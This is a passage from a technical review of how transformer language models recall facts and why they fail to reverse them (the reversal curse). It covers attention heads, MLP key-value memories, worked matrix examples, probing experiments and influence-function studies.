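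The other high-scoring tokens support this explanation. The model ranked "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is connected to the Colosseum but is not a country. If the model selected only the correct attribute, there would be no reason to expect either token to rank so high. Both kinds of head also matter for accuracy. On prompts asking for a country, removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the model's prediction loss to about eight times its original value, and removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised it to about three and a half times.

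The two accounts disagree most clearly about whether the relation controls what the heads take from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads where it did, all involving countries. One of these heads attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) suggests that the relation has more control. It tested four models with 7–8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". At every layer, which heads attended to the subject depended far more on the relation than on the year.

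Niwa and colleagues then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation. From these heads' output, they removed only what came from the subject's last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads that contributed a similar amount. The relation therefore affects how these models read the subject. The models could still be adding up the heads' contributions, with the relation determining how much each head contributes.

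The categories also become less distinct in larger models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation's tokens but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete had evidently moved first to the relation's tokens, where the head picked it up. This indirect route could also explain why some extraction events still occur when the last position cannot attend to the subject.

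### Timing at the last position

Knockout shows when information reaches the last position, but the model may not use it immediately. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured when the relation and the entity each begin to control the output. The entity is the item the prompt asks about, such as France in "The capital of France is", so in a forward query it is the subject.

The method copies the hidden state at the last position from one prompt into another. Suppose the second prompt is "The capital of France is". If a state from "The capital of Japan is" makes the model answer "Tokyo", the state controls which entity the answer is about. If a state from "The official language of France is" makes it answer "French", the state controls the relation. Agarwal tested every second layer. He defined the onset as the first tested layer where the answer switched in more than 40% of cases,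 provided the next tested layer also exceeded 40%.

| Model | Layers in the model | Relation onset | Entity onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation gained control 10–16 layers before the entity, a gap of 31–44% of the model's depth. The gap depended on the threshold and shrank to 4–10 layers at 50%. The relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%.

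"French" is also the correct answer to the prompt that supplied the state, so the model could have copied a finished answer. To rule this out, Agarwal inserted a state from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". When the state was inserted in the middle layers, the model usually answered "French", which answers neither prompt but combines the relation from the first with the entity from the second. At the layer where this effect was strongest, it occurred in 79–86% of cases, while the model gave the copied answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%. "Japanese" became common only in later layers.

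The entity's late onset is consistent with the model identifying the entity early. When Agarwal replaced the hidden state at the entity's position in the early layers, the answer switched to the new entity 90–100% of the time, compared with only about 2.4% for replacing the state at the last position. In the late layers, replacement succeeded 2–4% of the time at the entity's position and 88–97% at the last position, because the last position had already received the information needed for the answer.

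In the first few layers, replacing the state over "France" with the state over "Japan" is almost the same as typing a different word. The early result therefore shows that the state identifies the country, but not that it already contains the capital. Five of the eight types of prompt also asked for a word form or an opposite, such as the past tense of "walk", so the order may be a general feature of prompts like these and not specific to facts.

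Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, provide separate evidence that the relation reaches the last position mostly from tokens outside the subject. They trained linear probes to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed from the outputs of attention heads at the last position, just before the object. The probes were right about 90% of the time, but only about 65% when limited to what the heads had taken from the subject's last token. Chance accuracy was 20%. Part of the 65% could come from the type of subject, since a river and a politician appear in different relations.

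### What the readout requires

The hidden state at the subject's position can contain what the model needs to answer long before the last position uses it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) copied the subject's hidden state from one layer into all the layers above it, which stopped any further processing there. The earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. When they replaced the subject's state with that of another entity from this layer onwards, more than 94% of the predictions failed.

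The state at that layer was often not enough by itself. When the higher layers received it but the lower ones received another entity's states, predictions failed 44.5% of the time in Llama and 56% in Qwen. The readout therefore also uses earlier layers' states at the subject's position. This experiment does not show whether the state already contains the answer or only identifies the subject well enough for later components to derive it.

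Niwa and colleagues come closer to showing that the hidden state over the subject contains the answer. They compared prompts that differed only in the year, such as 2010, when Ronaldo played for Real Madrid, and 2020, when he played for Juventus. They took the hidden state at the last token of the name from one prompt and inserted it into the other. This raised the score of the team that matched the inserted state, lowered the score of the other team, and barely changed the scores of his teams from other years. The name and the relation were the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the shift. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The state over the name must therefore have carried information that favoured one particular object.

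Attention can read from selected positions and transform the information there, but it cannot retrieve a fact from a name whose hidden state has no usable connection to the answer. In the forward direction, training provides this connection. Enrichment has usually brought the hidden state at "Music" close enough to "Apple" for the heads to extract the answer, and sometimes a head's own weights complete the association.

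## Why the same lookup returns nothing when the object is given

The model processes the reverse query "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" in the same steps as a forward query. It enriches the representation at the last token of the name, "Pfeiffer", and then attention heads at "is" read from that representation.

The lookup fails at the MLP layers. When the model was trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it had to predict the mother's name partly from what it had computed at "Cruise", so training attached information about her to the keys that "Cruise" activates. "Pfeiffer" activates other keys, and training didn't attach Tom Cruise to them because the hidden state over her name only had to help predict the text after it, such as a full stop. Enrichment still happens at "Pfeiffer", but it can retrieve only what the model learned from text in which her name came first.

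Attention then has no subject name to extract. Some heads may still respond to the word "son" by promoting men's names in general, much as relation heads promote countries, but nothing favours "Tom" over other men's names. The model would then give plausible answers that are right no more often than chance, which is consistent with the reverse scores in the experiments on invented people.

The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* puts more weight on rarity. Tom Cruise appears in a lot of text, so a model benefits from learning facts about him, but Mary Lee Pfeiffer appears so rarely that learning what follows her name is hardly worth the capacity. Rarity probably widens the gap for celebrities and their parents, but it cannot explain the failure on invented people, because each name appeared in the same number of training documents as its description.

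### Nanda's lookup-table argument

Neel Nanda, who researches the internals of language models, argued in a Twitter thread in September 2023 that the reversal curse is what one should expect from a transformer. He describes a learned fact as an entry in a lookup table that works in one direction. His argument has four premises:

1. To complete "Tom Cruise's mother is", the model must recognise Tom Cruise among all possible inputs and connect him to the right output among all possible outputs. It has to make this connection at a single token position.
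2. Recognising a name uses the input weights of an MLP unit (its key). An early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", where a unit fires if the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom".
3. Producing a name uses the unit's output weights (its value). These promote "Mary" as the next token. They also store "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" for later, and late attention heads carry those to the following positions once the model has produced "Mary".
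4. Training on the sentence strengthens this entry alone. An entry from the mother to the son would use different weights, and the error signal for one entry does not reach the other.

Written out for both directions, the entries would look like this:

| Entry | What the key detects | What the value promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Son to mother | "Cruise", with "Tom" just before it | "Mary", then "Lee", then "Pfeiffer" |
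| Mother to son | "Pfeiffer", with "Mary Lee" just before it | "Tom", then "Cruise" |

The asymmetry is worse for names that span several tokens. A model can recognise "Tom Cruise" only at the last token, "Cruise", but to write the name it must first predict "Tom" and keep "Cruise" for later. Even if the model already had some link from the mother to the son, it would still have to convert a pattern for recognising his name into a way of writing it.

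The second and third premises simplify what happens in real models, where recall draws on many units across many layers and no single unit is likely to hold the fact about Tom Cruise's mother. The argument still holds, because it depends only on the weights that recognise a name being different from the weights that produce it, and they differ however many units are involved.

The fourth premise depends on what else is in the training data. Nanda wrote that he could think of no fix, and a reader suggested training on reversed text. Nanda agreed that this should work but said it would sidestep the problem, because the training data would then contain the facts in both orders. If his account is right, a model trained this way learns a second entry, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of separate entries in models that answer in both directions.

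The account also explains why models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. An attention head can copy the name from the prompt using a general copying ability, so the model doesn't need a stored entry for this family.

### A memory with two facts

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) applies the idea of a matrix memory, $W k = v$, to image generators. A small version of this memory shows the same asymmetry exactly.

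Suppose that an MLP layer has learned two facts, both with the city first: Paris is the capital of France, and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. Let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the keys that the layer computes at "Paris" and "Tokyo", and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the values that lead to "France" and "Japan". Let $k_3$ be the key at "France". Assume that the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the product of any two different keys is 0, and that the same holds for the values. The matrix that stores both facts is

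$$W = v_1 k_1^{\top} + v_2 k_2^{\top}$$

With $k_1 = (1,0,0)$, $k_2 = (0,1,0)$, $k_3 = (0,0,1)$, $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1)$, this is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forward query for Paris retrieves France:

$$W k_1 = v_1 (k_1^{\top} k_1) + v_2 (k_2^{\top} k_1) = v_1 \cdot 1 + v_2 \cdot 0 = v_1$$

The reverse query supplies "France", and the layer returns nothing:

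$$W k_3 = v_1 (k_1^{\top} k_3) + v_2 (k_2^{\top} k_3) = 0$$

The third column of $W$, the only one that affects the output for $k_3$, contains only zeros. The hidden state at "France" therefore keeps its existing content but gains nothing about Paris from this layer.

Keys in a real model are not perfectly orthogonal. France and Paris appear in similar text, so their keys probably overlap a little. Suppose that the key at "France" is actually

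$$k_3' = 0.1\,k_1 + 0.2\,k_2 + 0.97\,k_3$$

The layer then returns

$$W k_3' = 0.1\,v_1 + 0.2\,v_2$$

This is a faint mix of France and Japan, about a fifth as strong as a proper retrieval. It contains only objects. In fact every output of $W$ is a combination of $v_1$ and $v_2$, whatever the key, so no query can make this layer write a value for Paris that it never stored. (In practice $v_1$ might lean slightly towards "Paris" because the two words are related. With invented facts that pair names and descriptions at random, there is no reason to expect even that.)

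In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, along with worked examples for 1,000 of them. When the instructions gave the question before the answer, the models answered more than 80% of the other 100 questions correctly. When the instructions gave the answer first, they got less than 7% right. That is better than picking trained answers at random, but the team points out that a model could do this well by reusing its answers to related questions. Overlapping keys would cause this kind of error, because a key that partly matched those of similar questions would retrieve their answers, but the experiment did not look inside the models.

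The matrix does contain the information required for the reverse query. Its transpose, which swaps rows and columns, takes France back to Paris:

$$W^{\top} v_1 = k_1 (v_1^{\top} v_1) + k_2 (v_2^{\top} v_1) = k_1$$

This requires no extra training, because $W^{\top}$ holds the same six numbers as $W$. But when a model processes a prompt, it multiplies by $W$, not $W^{\top}$. Training does multiply by $W^{\top}$ to carry the error signal from a layer's output back to its input, but it uses the result only to adjust weights. The model also can't feed $v_1$ back into $W$, because keys and values have different lengths in this example. They also differ in a real MLP layer, where a key has one number for each unit and a value has the length of the hidden state.

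Even if the model recovered $k_1$, the pattern the layer uses to recognise Paris, it would still have to turn it into the vector that produces the word "Paris". Wang and Sun consider this mismatch one of the main causes of the reversal curse. Some models may learn to get round these obstacles. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that in models that can reverse facts, the transpose of a matrix fitted to "husband" also identifies wives.

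### Stored but out of reach

A fact can therefore be present in the weights but unreachable from the object. The model can still use the fact when a question supplies both names. The product $v^{\top} W k$ measures how well a key and a value match. It is $v_1^{\top} W k_1 = 1$ for Paris and France, and $v_1^{\top} W k_2 = 0$ for Tokyo and France. If the question names both cities, the model can find the capital of France by running the forward lookup on each and checking which one leads to France. If the association were missing from the weights, offering the candidates would not help.

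Listing the possible answers in the question helps a great deal. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7–13 billion parameters on the same kind of invented people, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the range of scores across the six models when the question gave the description and asked for the name. The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the response. Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice.

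| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first (the question reverses the order) | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first (the question keeps the order) | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The first row is what we would expect from a lookup that runs from name to description. The models could not produce the name from the description, but they could usually pick it out, because the options gave them names to look up. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models recalled a fact with a name as its subject 82–97% of the time.

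The models in the second row could give the name from the description without help, yet they did no better than guessing when shown four names. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. A model that had learned "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne" started from one of the wrong options, stated that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose Pendleton. To answer correctly, the model must be able to look up the name from the description and must also start from the description. The result also counts against a simpler explanation of the first row, that the models chose the name they had most often seen near the description. That method should have worked in the second row too, because the names and descriptions appeared together in both sets.

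The pattern extends to much larger models and real facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on facts from Wikipedia. All but one recalled fewer facts when asked in reverse. With multiple choice, however, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and struggle only to recall it. But the multiple-choice results don't establish this, because a model that stored the facts only in the forward direction could check each option in turn. The models' training text also probably stated many of the facts in both orders.

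Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Reasoning lets a model list candidate subjects and run the forward lookup on each, which would make an open question more like multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored. Their study measured only answers, so it does not show whether the models searched this way.

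### Tied embeddings and later layers

Models with tied embeddings reuse the embedding matrix at the output, so the word "France" has the same vector whether the model reads it or predicts it. This might seem to let a link from Paris to France also work backwards.

It would not, because the weights between the two ends can still be asymmetric. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse a minimal model that uses one fixed vector per token for both purposes and a single weight matrix $\Theta$. The scores for $y$ after $x$ and for $x$ after $y$ are

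$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = x^{\top} \Theta\, y, \qquad \text{score}(x \mid y) = y^{\top} \Theta\, x$$

The two scores are equal for every pair only if $\Theta$ is symmetric. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the scores are different entries of the matrix, $\Theta_{ij}$ and $\Theta_{ji}$. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove for this model and a simplified one-layer transformer that gradient descent on one order can raise the first entry without raising the second. A symmetric matrix would solve this problem, but a model that learned "John is tall" would then also learn to write "tall is John".

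Later layers have no general way to take the state at "France" and find which city leads to it. That would require access to the earlier layer's weights, where the facts are stored, and a layer receives only hidden states. A later layer could store its own entry from France to Paris, but the model would have to learn each such entry separately from text.

The same team tested whether depth helps in practice. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on pairs of invented entities, each a single token. The training data included 140 pairs in both directions, so the model could learn that the two relations were inverses, and another 60 pairs in one direction only. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but for the missing directions, the probability of the right answer stayed at or below chance. When the team gave the model one entity as input, the score of its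 partner was high for every direction in the training data and close to zero for the missing ones. Long names can't be the cause here because each name was a single token, although the 800-token vocabulary makes this setup much simpler than real language.

Reversal is still possible for an autoregressive model. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, confirmed the failure in a one-layer transformer that uses the same token vectors for input and output. After training on forward facts alone, the model gave every subject the same score when it received an object, much as we would expect from the empty column of $W$. They then added training sentences that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", and the model could answer the reverse queries.

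The same approach partly worked in a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The team fine-tuned it on 100 randomly matched couples, with forward facts ("The name of Alice's husband is Bob") and identities. It then answered about half of the reverse queries, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. Plain identities for both partners did not help. The version that succeeded used sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These never state that Bob's wife is Alice, but unlike the forward facts, they train the model to produce "Alice" in answer to a question about a wife. Ma and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers to 10% when they had three tokens, as one would expect if recognising a long name and producing it are separate tasks.

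### Measuring the effect of one order on the other

To estimate how word order matters in the original training of large models, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a method that requires no retraining. An influence function approximates how much a model's output would change if one more text joined its training data. If $z$ is the text, $L$ is the training loss and $f$ is the log-probability of a particular completion, the influence of $z$ is

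$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

With the minus sign, the last factor gives the direction in which training on the text would push the weights. The first factor describes how the completion's log-probability responds to changes in the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. It is too large to compute exactly, so the team approximated it.

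They first searched real training data. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model all mentioned the office before George Washington's name. Grosse and colleagues then wrote their own training sentences about an invented fact, so that the model could not already know it. The prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion was "Zorald Pfaff". The estimated influence of the sentences depended on their order and content:

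- Sentences that gave the office first and the name second had a high influence, and rewording them made little difference as long as the meaning and order stayed the same.
- Sentences without the name had almost none.
- Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence than those that gave it second, but more than zero.

The remaining influence of the name-first sentences came only from the presence of "Zorald Pfaff", which makes the name slightly more likely anywhere. When the team deleted the office from these sentences, leaving the name without the fact, the influence stayed the same. It was therefore not a weak sign of reversal, and the model had learned nothing usable from these sentences about who was president. The team got the same result with a second invented fact, that a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium.

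The effect also appeared in translation. When the largest model (52 billion parameters) translated from English to Mandarin, the texts that influenced it most were mainly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues say that putting the Mandarin first cut the influence at least tenfold, but in the example they print it fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so adding the English after it made little difference.

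Grosse and colleagues explain the effect in nearly the same way as Nanda. The lower layers begin processing the names a model reads, but the upper layers form its detailed predictions. If layers do not share weights, changing how the lower layers represent George Washington does not directly change how the upper layers predict his name.

The method estimates the effect of a small change around the final weights, so it could miss a model that learns to reverse facts through a larger reorganisation during training. It also covers only the MLP weights, which are the ones the lookup-table argument concerns, so it would miss a link from object to subject that ran through the attention heads or the embeddings.

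## Looking for the subject inside the object's representation

One can test whether "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" leads to Tom Cruise by looking for him in the hidden state over her name, which is more direct than using influence functions. Researchers have often probed subjects for their attributes but seem to have rarely probed objects for their subjects.

### What a fair probe needs

A probe for the reverse direction could copy the design that Ravfogel and colleagues used on subjects, with the roles swapped. It would start from $x_o^{\ell}$, the hidden state at the last token of the object, and try to produce $w_s$, the row of the output matrix for the first token of the subject's name:

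$$M_r\, x_o^{\ell} + b_r \approx w_s$$

A high score would be good evidence of a pointer to the subject only if the experiment met five conditions:

1. The object appears without its subject. Otherwise attention can copy the subject's name into the object's hidden state. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a suitable set-up, in which Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B receive the name of a place or historical figure by itself and the probe reads the state at its last token.
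2. The training text stated the facts in one direction only. If it also contained "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", the model could have learned that as a separate fact. In practice, this condition requires invented facts.
3. The relation is one-to-one, so that there is one particular subject to find.
4. The probe works on pairs that it did not train on. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a linear map can usually match 1,000 objects to 1,000 subjects perfectly, even if the pairs are random.
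5. An intervention shows that the model uses what the probe reads. For example, an experimenter could replace that part of the hidden state with the same part from another mother's name, and check whether her son becomes a more likely answer.

The last condition matters because information that is easy to read may have little effect on the answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared several directions in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B on a task that required tracking a changing situation. The direction that a probe could read most accurately had a much smaller effect on the answer than the average difference between paired prompts.

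As with subjects, the probe needs a baseline, such as the same probe run on the name's input embeddings. *World Properties without World Models* compares hidden states with ordinary word embeddings, after reducing both to 300 dimensions so that the longer vectors have no advantage.

A low score would be harder to interpret, because the link could exist in a form the probe cannot detect. But attention heads apply the same matrices to every name, so a pointer they could use would probably be fairly regular, and a linear map would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

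There seems to be no published experiment that meets all five conditions, although several come close.

### Probing the names of invented relatives

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* comes closest to a direct test. The team trained 27 models from scratch on text about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The text gave every relation for half of the families, but for the rest it left out the statements about fathers and mothers and kept those about sons and daughters. All the models learned the training text perfectly, but only some could work out the missing parents. Those models had all been trained with a fairly strong penalty on large weights.

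The researchers took one vector for each person, the hidden state at the last token of the name. For each relation they then fitted a matrix that scores pairs of people:

$$\text{score}_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

For the relation "husband", a high score means that $o$ is the husband of $s$. The team can therefore use the same matrix to look for a woman's husband or, transposed, a man's wife. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on another 125. All members of a family share a middle and last name, so a probe that detected only the family and the relation would be right a third of the time.

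The probe was right more than 95% of the time in the middle layers of a model that could infer the missing parents, but only about a third of the time at every layer of a model that could not. This suggests that the first model had links between relatives in its hidden states and the second did not. However, all the families in the probing experiment came from the half with complete information, so the training text had named both each woman's husband and each man's wife. The experiment therefore does not show whether training in one direction creates a link in the other.

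The low score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model that failed to infer the missing parents had learned these marriages in both directions and could complete either sentence correctly. Its weights must have contained some route from husband to wife that the probe did not detect. The team also did not intervene on what the probe found. They suggest that particular attention heads may compare the two names, but leave testing this to future work.

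Coda-Forno and colleagues also used probes to compare forward and reverse facts, but in models that had learned by filling in masked words.

### Training a model to name the subject

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran a test that needs no probe in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Every biography began with the person's name. They then fine-tuned the models to name half of the people from their attributes and tested the models on the other half.

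This test can pick up information that a linear probe would miss, because a probe reads only what is available in a simple form, while fine-tuning can change how the model processes the attributes. If the attributes' hidden states contained information identifying the right names in some consistent form, the model should have had a good chance of learning to use it from 50,000 examples.

Accuracy on the other half was close to zero. The models could not give even the person's first name when the question listed all six attributes. Giving each person five differently worded biographies didn't help, nor did putting the full name at the start of every sentence or mixing the questions into the original training. Larger models trained on 50 times as many people also failed. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the first mention of the name.

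The same procedure worked well in the forward direction. After training on five varied biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, models answered more than 96% of questions about the attributes of people outside the fine-tuning set. A companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found that a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly soon after the name. The models had therefore stored the facts in an accessible form, but only under the person's name.

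Single attributes in the test do not meet the one-to-one condition. Thousands of people may share a field of study, so the hidden state for that field could not identify one person, and the model would have to combine several attributes. This makes the task harder but is unlikely to explain the whole failure, because models did better on the same questions when the training text put the attributes first. The test also measures only answers, so it could miss a trace of the name that fine-tuning cannot turn into an answer.

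### Inverting the map from subject to object

Linear maps from subjects to objects offer another possible way back. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* approximated the forward computation as $o \approx Ws + b$, and its authors did invert $W$. However, they did so to edit the subject's hidden state, not to find a subject from its object. Suppose the model predicts that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, and the researchers want it to predict the guitar. They calculated the change needed in the state over his name as

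$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. The vector $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet", and $o'$ is the one from which it predicts "guitar" for Cat Stevens. For some relations, adding $\Delta s$ changed the model's answer about as reliably as inserting Cat Stevens's own hidden state.

This is evidence that the forward lookup uses the information the linear map captures. It does not test whether the object's representation contains a pointer back to the subject, because $o'$ comes from the end of a prompt that already names Cat Stevens, not from the hidden state over the word "guitar". Any information about him in $o'$ could have come from the prompt.

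Inverting the map also recovers only part of the subject's state. If the approximation were exact, the result would be

$$W^{\dagger}(o - b) = W^{\dagger}W s$$

which keeps only what $W$ passed on. For the relation "plays the instrument", that may be little more than what all guitarists have in common. With a one-to-one relation, the remaining part could in principle identify the subject. But the linear maps tended to work worst when the answers were names of people or companies. For company chief executives, no linear method matched the model's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the heads of 69 companies.

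Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverse to classify subjects. They applied it to the states for an object such as "France" and averaged the results into one direction representing "located in France". To classify a new city, they checked which country's direction best matched the city's hidden state. This method was correct 81% of the time across many relations in Llama-2-7B, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier. Replacing one direction with another also made the model favour the new object in 78% of cases.

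A map from objects back to subjects can therefore affect what happens inside a model, but this one finds a category of subjects, such as French cities. Chanin and colleagues excluded one-to-one relations such as capitals because they needed a second subject with the same object to test each direction. Their object states also came from prompts that named a subject, such as "Paris is located in the country of".

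*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) split these maps into the constant $b$ and the term that depends on the subject, then combined parts from different relations. The constant for "capital" produced 12 correct capitals with the subject term for "largest city", as many as with the subject term for "capital". This suggests that the constant carries most of the information about the relation, while $W$ mainly carries information about the subject. If so, inverting $W$ would largely recover the subject that the prompt supplied, not a link stored in the weights.

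### When the prompt states the fact

An object's token can carry a link to its subject when both are in the prompt. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The paper found that when the model was asked what a character believed was in a container, it used a mechanism the paper calls a lookback.

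The model first labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. At "coffee", it stores the labels for the second character, the second container and the second drink in that token's hidden state. When the question asks about Carla and her container, the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt. The team calls these copies the pointer, and the copies of the same labels stored at "coffee" the address. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the payload, which is the information held next to the address. Here the payload is the label for the second drink, which the model uses in another lookback to retrieve the word "coffee".

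The address is the part most like a pointer to the subject, because it sits on the object's token and identifies the person the object belongs to. To test whether the model used the address, the researchers swapped the addresses and payloads of the two drinks. In layers 33–38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

They tested the pointer by copying the hidden state from the end of another prompt, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they inserted this state in layers 34–52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the story it was given. The inserted state must have contained information about which drink to look for, because a finished answer would have produced "tea". The model answered "tea" only when they inserted the state after layer 56.

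These links depend on the prompt. Attention at "coffee" can retrieve information about Carla because her name comes earlier in the story, and a label such as "second character" means nothing outside that story. In a reverse query about a fact from training, the prompt doesn't contain the subject, so the model would have to identify it from its weights.

Even when the prompt supplies a link, the model may not use it for every question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or honesty. A probe could read a character's trait both from the text about that character and from the text about the next one. In the next character's text, the trait appeared in a direction nearly unrelated to the first, which they call the prior-entity slot.

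The model used this slot to find who came after Alice in a list, or whether two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. But when asked for the name of the tall character, it used the text about that character instead of the slot, although the slot also contained the answer. Similarly, a probe that found Tom Cruise in the state over "Pfeiffer" could have found information that the model does not use to name her son.

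### The case for a stored two-way link

The best evidence that models store links in both directions comes from their answers, not their hidden states. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and treated whichever name came first on the page as the subject. For example, the page on the Scottish band Love and Money says that Bobby Paterson was its bassist. The direct question is who the band's bassist was, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again.

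Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions when the questions were open, but not when they were multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from Paterson to the band should struggle in both formats. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the object in the original context. This might favour direct questions, but the pattern remained when they included all the facts. It also held when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

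However, the forward lookup could produce the same multiple-choice results without any pointer at "Paterson", because the options give the model four bands to check. The model can enrich all four names in parallel, each at its own position, so checking four bands takes no more layers than looking up one. Attention then only has to find the band whose attributes match the bassist in the question.

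This explanation is an inference, since Calderon and colleagues did not examine hidden states. It does not explain why reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models, but the wrong options may have made some reverse questions easier. In this example, the question rules out one of the options, Friends Again.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues let us compare the two explanations because some of their invented facts put the description first. In "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", the description is the subject and the name is the object. If training had created a two-way link, the model should be able to retrieve the description from the name.

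Training that put the description first apparently did not give the models a usable pointer from the name to the description. When the question gave the name and offered four descriptions, the six models scored 24–28% on these facts, about the same as guessing. A usable pointer should have raised those scores. The models scored 65–75% on the same type of question when training had put the name first.

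The result also shows that models do not always use the forward lookup to check their options. They could have looked up each description and chosen the one that led to Hawthorne, but apparently did not because of their bias towards starting from names. Four of the models started from a name 90–99% of the time when asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing one of the descriptions. The original chat models, before any fine-tuning, showed the same tendency when asked about real celebrities.

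To look for the same tendency inside the models, the team calculated a saliency score for each attention route in layer $\ell$:

$$I_{\ell} = \left| \sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}} \right|$$

The score multiplies each attention weight $A$ by an estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight changed slightly, then adds the results across heads. In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, routes from names to the answer scored much higher than routes from descriptions in the middle and later layers. This comparison used only the highest-scoring name and the highest-scoring description, which favors whichever type appears more often, but names scored higher even when the question contained one name and four descriptions. These scores support the idea that recall starts from names, but they are weaker evidence than attention knockout, which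 blocks the routes.

Accuracy was still close to chance after 20 passes through the description-first facts, instead of the usual three. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with questions about those people.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models can understand that "A is B" also means "B is A", but have trouble recalling the fact backwards. Their results fit one-way storage better. When given a name, the models succeeded if the name had come before the description in training, and failed if it had come after. If the stored links worked equally well in both directions, this order should have made little difference. The same pattern appeared in a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters. However, all the models learned these facts through fine-tuning, so the results do not rule out that models such as GPT-5 form two-way links during their original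 training.

Checking the options also cannot explain how GPT-5 answered 74% of the open reverse questions, which had no options. It must have had some way to get from those objects to their subjects, which it probably learned from text that mentions them in both orders. A question counts as "reverse" because of the order in which one Wikipedia page mentions the subject and object, but another page or a news article could easily mention Paterson first and then his band.

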